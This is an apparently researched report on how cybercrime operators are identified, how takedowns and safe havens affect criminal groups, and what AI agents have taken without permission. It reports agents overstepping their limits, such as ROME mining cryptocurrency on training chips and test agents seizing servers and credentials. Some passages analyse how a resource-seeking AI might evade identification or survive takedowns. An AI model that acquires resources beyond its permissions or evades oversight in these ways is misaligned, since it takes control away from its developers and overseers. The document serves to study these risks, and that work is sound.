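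*Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that grouping cryptocurrency addresses incorrectly can lead to missed or false convictions, and that data for checking the groups is hard to get. A group of addresses is therefore better as a lead than as proof. Prosecutors have a much stronger case if they also have an exchange's account records or the private keys from a suspect's computer.

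### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

In May 2021, the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid 75 bitcoin. A month later, the US government seized 63.7 of them, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. JURIST's *DOJ announces recovery of millions paid in ransom to pipeline hackers* (2021) reports that the FBI followed the ransom through several transfers to a single address, for which it had the private key. The affidavit didn't explain how the FBI got the key, which nobody can work out from Bitcoin's public ledger.

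The government recovered 85% of the bitcoins paid in the ransom, but they were worth only about half of the original $4.4 million because bitcoin's price had fallen. Elliptic reported that 85% was also the affiliate's share, so DarkSide's developers probably kept theirs. The government announced the seizure without naming a suspect, so tracing can cost criminals most of a ransom even while they remain anonymous.

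### Old names and email addresses

Tracing a bitcoin wallet may reveal little about its owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues examined an address, widely linked to the Silk Road drug market, that had received 613,326 bitcoin in eight months and at its peak held 5% of all the bitcoin in existence. They followed some of the coins to exchanges but did not learn who ran the market.

A tax investigator, Gary Alford, found Ross Ulbricht's name in mid-2013 with ordinary web searches. A user called "altoid" had advertised Silk Road on two forums in January 2011, just as the site was opening. In October 2011, altoid posted a job advertisement on one of the forums and asked applicants to write to Ulbricht's personal email address. The FBI separately found and copied a Silk Road server in Iceland, which helped identify Ulbricht as the site's administrator. In October 2013, agents arrested him in a San Francisco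 library while he was logged in as the administrator.

Alexandre Cazes made a similar mistake when he opened AlphaBay, a larger drug market, in December 2014. The site's welcome emails contained his personal Hotmail address. Police learned of this two years later and found that he had used the same address, with his real name and his AlphaBay nickname, on a French technology forum in 2008. The address led them to Cazes, and his spending helped prosecutors build their case. He owned luxury cars and several properties that he could not have afforded on the income from his small web-design company.

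### Boasts and informants

The Mirai botnet knocked Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days, starting on 22 September 2016. About a week later, someone calling himself "Anna-Senpai" published its source code. In January 2017, KrebsOnSecurity (2017) identified him as Paras Jha, a student who co-owned a company that sold protection against such attacks. Silicon Republic's *Has Krebs unmasked the creator of IoT DDoS worm Mirai?* attributes the discovery to clues left by hackers who had boasted about their work. Security Affairs reports that a former colleague also told Krebs that Jha had admitted his role.

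Jha and his business partner, Josiah White, later pleaded guilty. Jha began attacking his university's network in November 2014 (TechTarget's *Mirai creators and operators plead guilty to federal charges*), more than two years before anyone publicly named him. This history also helped to expose him, because Krebs found the first clues after realising that Mirai was the latest in a family of botnets in use for nearly three years (HotHardware's *Krebs Calls Out Rutgers University Student As Author Of Mirai DDoS Botnet*).

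In February 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identified "Dort", the alleged operator of the Kimwolf botnet, as Jacob Butler of Ottawa. An email address linked to Dort's early accounts shared a password with just one other address, which someone had used in 2015 to register web domains in Butler's name. Dort's business partner also wrote in 2022 that he worked only with "Jacob". Butler denied running the botnet and said that somebody was impersonating him and had probably cloned his voice.

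Police had also obtained evidence from Kimwolf's command-and-control server. In December 2025, an employee of the network company Lumen noticed that the server was running on Lumen's equipment, and a search warrant gave investigators its source code and login records. According to *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026), two accounts that discussed the botnet on the chat service Discord had been used on Butler's home internet connection in September. At other times, their user apparently hid behind VPNs, but two of the same VPN addresses appeared extensively in the server's administrator login records, which tied the accounts to the botnet.

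Boasts and statements from associates added to the evidence. One of the Discord accounts pointed readers to a security company's analysis of Kimwolf and claimed credit for naming a file in the malware. Two associates told investigators that Butler was Dort, though Peterson warned that one of them was worried about his or her own guilt and might be unreliable. Canadian police also reported finding videos Butler had recorded of himself launching attacks.

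Police searched Butler's home on 19 March 2026, and Dort reportedly called himself "#UNFEDDABLE" afterwards. Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026) reports that US prosecutors secretly charged Butler on 10 April. Canadian police arrested him in May. The evidence against him is sworn allegations, not court findings. The affidavit refers to another alleged partner only as "Snow", so identifying one member of a group may not identify the others.

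Small personal details can narrow the search for an operator. Cameron Wagenius, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to extorting two American telephone companies, had told people online that he was in the US Army and stationed in South Korea. KrebsOnSecurity published these clues less than a month before his arrest, according to its article *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026).

### Money and seized servers

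Tracing played a much larger part in the Bitfinex case. US investigators followed some of the stolen bitcoin through AlphaBay and a series of exchange accounts to accounts in the names of Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan. Someone had also used some of the money to buy a $500 Walmart gift card, part of which was redeemed through an account in Morgan's name. In January 2022, investigators decrypted a file in Lichtenstein's online storage that contained the private keys to about 2,000 addresses, and they used the keys to seize most of the stolen coins. Lichtenstein later admitted that he had also carried out the hack.

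LockBit's administrator was confident that nobody would find him, and had offered a large reward to anyone who could reveal his name. In May 2024, British and American authorities identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. They had seized LockBit's servers in February but did not say whether they found his name on them. The journalist Brian Krebs later connected email addresses in the US sanctions notice with forum accounts dating back to 2011. Khoroshev had left old traces too, but Krebs found them only after the authorities had named him.

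| Operator | First crime counted here | Identified | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulbricht, Silk Road | January 2011 | Mid-2013 | About 2½ years | Reused nickname and email address, copied server |
| Cazes, AlphaBay | December 2014 | December 2016 | 2 years | Reused nickname and email address |
| Jha, Mirai | November 2014 | January 2017 | 2 years 2 months | Boasts, former colleague |
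| Lichtenstein and Morgan, Bitfinex | August 2016 | By February 2022 | Up to 5½ years | Traced payments, spending, stored keys |
| Khoroshev, LockBit (alleged) | September 2019 | By May 2024 | Up to 4 years 8 months | Not disclosed, though police had seized servers |
| Butler, Kimwolf (alleged) | September 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | Reused names and passwords, boasts, informants, searched server |

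These times depend heavily on which crime the count starts from. Krebs named Jha only four months after the attack on his website. Dort's partner boasted in 2022 that the two had stolen more than $250,000 worth of Xbox accounts, and counting from then would turn Butler's six months into about four years. For Bitfinex and LockBit, the dates are when the authorities made the names public, though they may have known them much earlier.

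### Who is missing from the list?

Nobody has publicly identified the people who wrote the Conficker worm, the Shadow Brokers who leaked EternalBlue, or the BlackCat administrators who apparently kept the Change Healthcare ransom. Police may know more than they have announced, since the charges against Butler stayed secret for almost six weeks. Outsiders cannot tell an operator named in sealed charges from one nobody has found.

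Other operators stayed anonymous for years. "Stern", who led the group behind the Trickbot malware and later Conti, was active from about 2016. Leaked Conti messages exposed much of his work in 2022, but German police did not publicly identify him as Vitaly Kovalev until 2025. In 2023, US prosecutors named two Russians as the hackers who had allegedly started stealing from Mt. Gox in 2011. The Rapper Bot botnet had been attacking targets since at least 2021, four years before prosecutors charged its alleged administrator (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*).

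Payments can also identify an operator years later. Investigators came to suspect Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a coin-mixing service, partly because they traced 2011 payments for its web domain to an account in his name. Police arrested him in 2021, and a jury convicted him in 2024. An operator who becomes careful only after growing rich may already have made traceable payments.

The operators who have been identified also tend to be young people in countries where American or European police can make arrests. Jha was 21 when he pleaded guilty, and Butler was 23 when police arrested him. Markovic (2026), in *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested*, reports on a teenager suspected of running a group that Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, links to almost 1,000 attacks. Older professionals in places whose authorities tolerate or protect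 them may be more common than these cases suggest.

Conviction files can't give the probability of getting caught, because they cover only operators who were identified. If police identified 100 of 1,000 operators, and 90 of those 100 had reused an email address, the files would correctly show that 90% of identified operators made this mistake. But if 450 of the other 900 also made it, only 90 of the 540 who made it, or one in six, were identified. Researchers can't find the number of unidentified operators by counting nicknames, because a person may use several or share one with others.

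The times in the table have a similar bias. An operator who began in 2020 and is still unknown has no identification date, so an average of solved cases leaves out the longest waits. Most operators who stay hidden may also earn very little, in which case a successful operator's risk of being identified would be higher than the overall average. There is no reliable count of everyone who tried, so the record can't show whether this is true.

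### Which clues require a person?

A reused email address exposes an operator only if it leads back to their life before the crime. Ulbricht, Cazes and allegedly Butler had older accounts that contained their real names. An AI that began operating under a new identity would have no school email address or teenage gaming account to connect with it. It would also have no home internet connection of its own, and police could not catch it in person, as they caught Ulbricht in a library.

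An AI might not expose itself by boasting, because it might not want recognition or company. Informants can expose any operator who works with people, including an AI. If it hired people to launder money or host its computers, they could inform the police about it even without knowing it was an AI. Spending exposes a person through cars, houses and deliveries, but an AI's largest purchases would probably be computing power, which leaves billing records.

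Investigators can trace coins regardless of who or what controls them. If a legal order to an exchange led only to a stolen identity or a money mule, police could question the mule and the exchange could freeze the account. Investigators can also find and search a server without first knowing who owns it. The Lumen employee found Kimwolf's server from its traffic with other machines two months before Krebs named Butler, and the search warrant gave investigators the server's software and login records.

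## What do takedowns achieve, and why do some groups last?

Investigators can disable a criminal server before they know who runs it. These operations, called takedowns, often badly damage the group they target. But where researchers have measured total crime before and after, it usually returned to its earlier level within about four months. Some groups have a safe haven, a country or territory whose authorities tolerate, protect or employ cybercriminals. A haven keeps operators out of prison, but it often doesn't protect their servers, partners and income.

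### The tools

Police usually go after command-and-control servers and the web domains that lead to them. A court order can force a hosting company to give up a server, or a registrar (a company that sells domain names) to give up a domain. Investigators can then point the domain at their own server, so that infected devices contact it instead of the criminals' server. The researchers who briefly took over Torpig did the same. Redirecting the domain cuts off the operator and shows which devices are infected, but it doesn't remove the malware or fix the weakness that let it in.

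Arrests can stop the people who would otherwise rebuild, but they require the cooperation of the country where those people are. A country can impose sanctions without that cooperation. Sanctions make it illegal for people in that country to do business with a named person, so a victim may refuse to pay a ransom that might reach him.

Police can also infiltrate a criminal service and keep it running. The FBI once ran the servers of DarkMarket, a criminal forum, from its offices in Pittsburgh (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, *Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). Later, when police closed the drug market AlphaBay, many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, unaware that Dutch police were monitoring its server. This method collects evidence about customers and gives them a reason to distrust the next service they try.

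### The spam that came back

On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo, a hosting company in California, to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of suspicious activity, according to Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). This took the controllers of six major botnets offline (Light Blue Touchpaper, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, 2009). Martin attributes more than 75% of the world's daily spam to botnets controlled from McColo.

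Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70% after McColo was shut down. Clayton, in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop in email arriving at a British internet provider, but found that the shutdown disproportionately affected some of the makeshift methods used to detect spam. So a fall in total spam doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in the spam that gets past filters.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks. By January, Google had measured a 156% increase since November, which would put spam at about 77% of its old level if the increase started from the low point. Spam was back to its old level by the second half of March, according to Google's next quarterly review (2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, so the recovery was not limited to places the shutdown had missed.

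The disconnection had cut botnets off from their operators but left the infected computers and the demand for spam in place. In June 2009, the shutdown of another hosting company, 3FN, reduced spam by only 30%, according to Google figures quoted by CircleID (2009). Within a month, spam had risen 14% from its new low. Spammers may have learned to spread their servers across more companies, or 3FN may have hosted fewer of those servers than the first company did.

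### Measuring attacks for hire

The best evidence on takedowns concerns "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many booters send requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender's, so the servers' replies flood the victim. Researchers run decoy servers that look suitable for this. The decoys record each request, including the victim's address, without passing on the flood.

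Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records. A simple comparison of attacks before and after a police operation would mislead, because attacks had been increasing and also followed the school holidays. The researchers therefore fitted a model of roughly this form to the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + effect of the event

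The last term applies only in the weeks after an event. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, it was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were about 32% lower than the trend and season would predict. The researchers found five such falls:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
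| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. It did so after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent.

The researchers looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events in the news, so some of the matches could be coincidences. They found no consistent effect from court cases in general, which makes it less convincing that sentencings caused the two falls in attacks that followed them.

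Differences between countries make it more plausible that the Webstresser takedown caused the changes in attacks. Attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. In the Netherlands they more than doubled, apparently in retaliation against the Dutch police, who led the operation.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the December 2018 operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly resumed business at a new address.

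A much cheaper measure may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

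### The largest operation against booters

In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. It seized another 13 domains in May 2023. Vu and colleagues had helped by testing booters each week and ranking them by size, and they hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains saw. This gave them unusually good data, but they were also evaluating an operation they had supported.

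After the first round of takedowns, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine booters hit in both rounds had become quicker at rebuilding and typically needed an hour to get a newly registered domain working.

Their customers were slower to return. The replacement sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly identical names. Some operators gave up, and two advertised their source code and domains for sale or looked for freelance work.

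To measure attacks worldwide, the researchers compared four sources. The last column of this table converts their model's results into percentages in the same way as before:

| Source of the weekly count | Before December 2022 | After | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (attack types common among booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
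| Booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The 39% estimate, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 62%. Two of the sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the season may explain part of the fall a year later.

After the first round of takedowns, attacks recovered within six weeks and in some of the data exceeded their earlier level, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. The May 2023 seizures had no measurable effect on the total number of attacks. Two booters that together claimed more than half of all attacks had survived both rounds, and small new services replaced much of the lost supply.

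The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who tried to register. These sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum users began warning each other about police traps. Fewer people claimed that booters were legal than in an earlier study. Takedowns may therefore change who is willing to enter the trade without reducing attacks for long.

### Four botnets in March 2026

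On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the alleged operators. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that one of the main suspects was a 15-year-old in Germany.

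About 20 companies helped, including Akamai, which had been working to disrupt the botnets' control servers since late 2025. In April, American authorities also took action against 45 attack-for-hire platforms, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026).

The biggest attacks became much more common in the second quarter, when they should have become rarer if these operations had a large and immediate effect. Cloudflare stopped 130 attacks above one terabit per second from January to March, 805 from April to June, and 251 from July to September. Cloudflare's report on the third quarter (2026) says the fall may reflect the March operation, but 251 was still nearly twice the number in the first quarter. The operation may have prevented an even larger increase, but the quarterly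 totals can't show whether it did.

The total number of attacks also rose. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million in the third quarter, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Nearly all were short and small, which is typical of booters. Botnet traffic also remained heavy, and Cloudflare named two new variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

Other operators were ready to take over the vulnerable devices. The day before the March operation, researchers at Nokia had reported a new botnet based on Mirai that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). The new botnet removed rivals' malware from the boxes it captured. The four disrupted botnets had been competing for the same devices too, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).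 When police disable one botnet, they may therefore leave more devices for its rivals.

Fixing the devices removes this opportunity. In January 2026, the security company Synthient published details of the weakness that let Kimwolf reach devices behind home routers. The disclosure helped slow Kimwolf, but several other botnets then copied Kimwolf's method. Publication works best if device makers and network companies fix the weakness before other criminals learn to use it.

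### Emotet, LockBit and Operation Endgame

Emotet was a botnet that spread by email and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized its servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. They then used Emotet's update system to send those machines a file that would remove the malware in April. This left the operators fewer infected machines to recover than an ordinary seizure would have.

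Even so, Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, Trickbot, installed it on computers that Trickbot already controlled. Emotet's operators had lost their machines but kept their software, skills and business partners, and help from one partner was enough for them to start again. The takedown had stopped Emotet for about ten months. It was then active on and off until 2023, when it became mostly inactive.

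The ransomware group LockBit restored its website much faster, but its business recovered less well. In February 2024, a British-led operation seized 34 servers and took over the group's leak site, where police published information about LockBit itself. Affiliates who logged in found a message that police had their details. LockBit opened a new site within five days.

But affiliates now had reason to fear that working with LockBit would expose them. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on its alleged administrator, Dmitry Khoroshev, which also made paying the group legally risky. The NCA reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation. Chainalysis estimated that payments to the group fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. LockBit was much weaker, but it still released a new version of its software in September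 2025.

Operation Endgame, a police operation that began in May 2024, targets malware whose operators give other criminals initial access to victims' computers. The first round disabled more than 100 servers and led to four arrests. A second round in May 2025 disabled about 300 servers, and a third that November disabled more than 1,000. Some of the malware came back between rounds. Police targeted Bumblebee in the first round, but it had returned by October 2024, and they targeted it again in 2025. Danabot, a target in the second round, was back within six months.

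Server counts measure police work rather than its effect on crime. The average price of access to victims' networks, as reported by Darkweb IQ, fell by more than two thirds between early 2023 and early 2026. It should have risen if Endgame had made access scarce. The operation may still have raised costs for particular gangs, but access seems to have been plentiful in the market as a whole.

### When a group ends but the crime continues

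A takedown can end a group, force its members to regroup, or reduce the total amount of crime. There is good evidence that takedowns can end particular groups. Arrests ended Silk Road, and almost half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned.

Members also often regroup, especially when their leaders stay free. DarkSide shut down within days of attacking Colonial Pipeline, saying it had lost access to its servers. The FBI later linked many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers to DarkSide and its successor, BlackMatter, so some of the same people apparently kept working under new names.

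The evidence for a lasting fall in total crime is much weaker. The strongest evidence is from ransomware, where payments fell after their 2023 peak, though not to the level of 2022. But BlackCat also disappeared within weeks of the LockBit operation, and fewer victims were paying, so we can't tell from the annual totals how much each of these contributed to the fall.

However, a recovery in total crime is weak evidence of how well any one operator survives. A booter that came back with a tenth of its visitors had suffered badly, even if new competitors soon replaced the attacks it no longer sold. An AI trying to build up resources would likewise gain nothing from the criminal market's resilience if police disabled its servers and somebody else took over the business. It would have to recover as Emotet did, with copies, partners or money that the takedown had not reached.

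### What havens provide and what they want

Operators whose government won't arrest them have more chances to rebuild. The arrangements differ greatly, and so does the price:

| Haven | Main arrangement | What the criminals get | What the authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Tolerance, sometimes with links to intelligence agencies | Little risk of arrest if they avoid Russian victims | Useful hackers, stolen information and harm to rival countries |
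| Parts of Myanmar and Cambodia | Protection for payment | Land, electricity, guards and freedom from raids | Rent, fees and bribes |
| North Korea | Direct employment | Training, equipment and a wage | Most of the proceeds |

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and much Russian ransomware shuts itself down on computers set to Russian or the languages of certain neighbouring countries. This suggests an unwritten rule that criminals may attack foreigners but not people at home. The Russian government loses little by tolerating these criminals, and it can ask them for favours later.

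The case of Evgeniy Bogachev shows how much a state can limit the effect of a takedown by tolerating a cybercriminal. In June 2014, the United States and its partners took control of GameOver Zeus, the botnet he allegedly ran, which had infected up to a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. The botnet never fully recovered, but Bogachev remained free in Russia despite an American reward of $3 million. The security company Fox-IT found that somebody had also used the botnet to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets. This suggests that Russian intelligence may have had a use for him, though it doesn't prove that he worked for it.

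The evidence of state links is stronger for Evil Corp, a group accused of stealing more than $100 million from banks and their customers. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in December 2019 and said that its leader, Maksim Yakubets, had worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, since at least 2017. According to the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB officer, used his influence to protect the group after the sanctions. The NCA also says that Russian intelligence had asked Evil Corp to launch cyberattacks against NATO countries and spy on them.

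Evil Corp was protected at home, but sanctions made it harder for the group to get paid because American companies could break the law by paying it. The group kept operating by repeatedly renaming its ransomware to hide who was behind it, and some members later used LockBit's software instead.

Russia can also stop tolerating a group. In January 2022, the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and cooperation between the two countries broke down. The timing suggests that the arrests were at least partly a diplomatic gesture. Russian courts convicted eight of the men of offences involving payment cards and malware. Four received prison sentences of four and a half to six years in 2024. The other four received five years in 2025, but the court released them for time served.

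Protection in Myanmar is more openly commercial. In May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, an armed group near the Thai border, and accused it of leasing land to scam operators, selling them electricity and guarding their compounds. Myanmar's military government has relied on militias like this one to help hold border areas, so it has a reason not to interfere.

In Cambodia, the accusations involve politicians and officials. In 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a senator and businessman, over the alleged abuse of trafficked workers at a resort he owned. American prosecutors allege that Chen Zhi and his associates paid bribes and used political influence to protect the Prince Group's compounds. Cambodia nevertheless sent Chen to China in 2026, so paying officials doesn't guarantee protection against a powerful neighbour.

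Armed protectors can also lose their territory. Powerful families ran scam compounds in Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border, until rival armed groups attacked in October 2023 and captured the region's main town in January 2024. Chinese courts later tried members of the families, and in 2025 sentenced 11 people from one family's network to death.

North Korea protects its hackers and remote workers more reliably, because the state profits directly from their work. This haven is the safest, but it also gives them the least independence, because they can't leave to work for themselves.

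### Do long-lived groups need a haven?

If long life depended on a haven, groups without one would end quickly and groups with one would usually last. Several well-known cases don't fit:

| Group | Known or likely protection | Active | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | None alleged | 2014–2022 | Closed, with an attempted relaunch before an arrest in 2024 |
| Bitcoin Fog | None, operator lived in Sweden | 2011–2021 | Arrest |
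| Rapper Bot | None, alleged operator lived in Oregon | At least 2021–2025 | Seizure and criminal charges |
| DarkSide | Tolerance in Russia | 2020–2021 | Said that it had lost its servers |
| REvil | Tolerance in Russia | 2019–2021 | Foreign agencies hacked its servers |
| Conti | Tolerance in Russia | 2020–2022 | Leaks and closure |
| Evil Corp | Links to the FSB | About 2014 to at least 2022 | Sanctions, then new names and partners |

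In October 2021, foreign agencies hacked REvil's servers and forced it offline, despite Russia's tolerance of the group. Its main operation had already collapsed by the time the FSB arrested its members. Conti's leaders were also safe from American police, but the group's internal messages still leaked.

911 S5 is the clearest example of a large business that lasted without known state protection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, about 76 of its 150 dedicated servers belonged to American providers, which put them within reach of American authorities. After the service closed, YunHe Wang tried to rebuild it under another name. Police arrested him in Singapore in 2024 and seized more than 70 servers and 23 domains.

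However, a case listed as having "no known protection" may still have had some. Wang was a Chinese citizen, and China does not extradite its citizens, so he might have been safer if he had stayed in China. The table also contains only famous cases, so it can't show what share of groups survive with or without a haven.

911 S5 and Bitcoin Fog also had an advantage over ransomware groups because they sold services to other criminals and didn't have to contact victims. A ransomware attack on a fuel pipeline or a hospital can make the group behind it a priority for several governments. An operation that attracts less attention can survive for years in countries with capable police, so it has less need of a haven than a ransomware group does.

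Havens seem to prolong criminals' careers more than the lives of their groups. DarkSide lasted less than a year, but its members could apparently start again because nobody arrested them. This makes havens less valuable to an AI than to a human gang, since police can't put an AI in prison. An AI would benefit more from a place that refused to shut down its servers, although its customers, payment services and partners would often still be in other countries.

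## What have AI agents acquired without permission so far?

Every operator described so far was a person, though some used AI tools. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of the work in some crimes. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In some cases, a criminal directed the agent and stood to receive any money. In others, agents took things that nobody had told them to take. These cases are more relevant to whether an AI could gather resources for itself, but so far the agents in them have gained a lot of access and little or no money.

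### Extortion with an AI doing the work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. Claude did much of the intrusion work, studied stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, but occasionally higher. Anthropic banned the accounts but didn't report whether anyone paid.

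Coveware recorded a 15% payment rate for data theft without encryption. At that rate, two or three of the 17 organisations would have paid, for a total of $150,000 to $1.5 million if they met the demands in full. That would be a good income for one person, but far less than the leading ransomware groups receive.

Anthropic found that some North Korean remote workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. Claude was therefore already doing much of the work that some of them were paid for, while people supplied the identities, laptops and bank accounts.

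In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation that an AI model had carried out from start to finish, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding bitcoin. But it never saved the decryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data. The payment address was a well-known example from programming manuals, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. SecurityBuzz's *Inside the Extortion Operation With No One Behind the Keyboard* points out that the address is also a working wallet with many past transactions, so it is unclear whether the attacker could have collected a ransom.

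The attack involved more human help than it first seemed. According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person had chosen the victim, found the first login details and set up the infrastructure. At the time, nobody outside Sysdig had confirmed the account, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

Established criminals seem to have got more out of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of these operations took about 34 hours to obtain more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can give access to an account without its password, from over 40 organisations. AI agents did almost all the work, according to IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques*.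 In another case, suspected members stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider.

The FBI's $70 million estimate for ShinyHunters doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were unusual, so the cases can't show how often criminals get this much help from AI. Some attacks still divide the work between people and software. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware operation in which a person apparently carried out some parts and an AI agent others.

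### A simulated $4.6 million

Unlike extortion, some cryptocurrency thefts need no cooperation from the victim. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency automatically, and a flaw in its code can let a thief take the money. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to measure how much AI agents could take this way. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025 and recreated them in a simulator, so no real money was at risk.

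Models might have learned about some of these attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together found working attacks on 19 of them. The attacks took up to $4.6 million in simulated money.

This figure doesn't show what an AI could earn. The researchers had picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable, so the agents spent nothing on checking contracts without flaws, and real thieves had already exploited the same flaws. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, a large sum that an AI with nothing would have to borrow or do without. The attacks took place in a simulator, where nobody freezes stolen coins or charges a fee to launder them. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value, and the other 17 attacks were worth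 only about $370,000 together.

Another test came closer to measuring profit. The researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in a simulator. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218.

Those were all the contracts created on a single blockchain over six months that met the researchers' criteria. Two such searches a year would earn about $440, less than 1% of the cost of renting a B200 chip. An AI could also search other blockchains and older contracts, but it would have competitors. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

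These results are probably out of date. In 2025, the simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months as new models appeared. The number of tokens needed for a successful attack also fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. Newer models would probably make a larger profit, unless contract owners used them to find and fix the flaws first.

### Mining on the developer's own chips

In three other cases, agents went beyond their instructions while a company or government body was training or testing them:

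| Agents | What they gained | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, from an Alibaba-affiliated team | Use of some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency | On and off over several training runs | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |
| OpenAI's test agents | Control of servers, login details and some private data | 10–13 July 2026 at Hugging Face, until 19 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July |
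| Agents in a British government test | Online accounts and brief access to an outsider's test system | 25–28 July 2026 | The testers' security team on 28 July |

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a hacker or a network error. When the alerts kept returning, they compared them with their own records and found that the alerts coincided with times when the agent was running code. ROME had diverted some of the graphics chips meant for its training to mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, though its tasks required neither.

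The researchers don't report how much ROME mined, how long the mining lasted before the first alert, or who would have received the coins. They call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which would mean it served some other goal. But they also say the mining wasn't needed for the agent's tasks, and they don't explain what the money would have been for. ROME was trained on about a million collections of public code, so it may have reproduced a mining program without any plan to make money.

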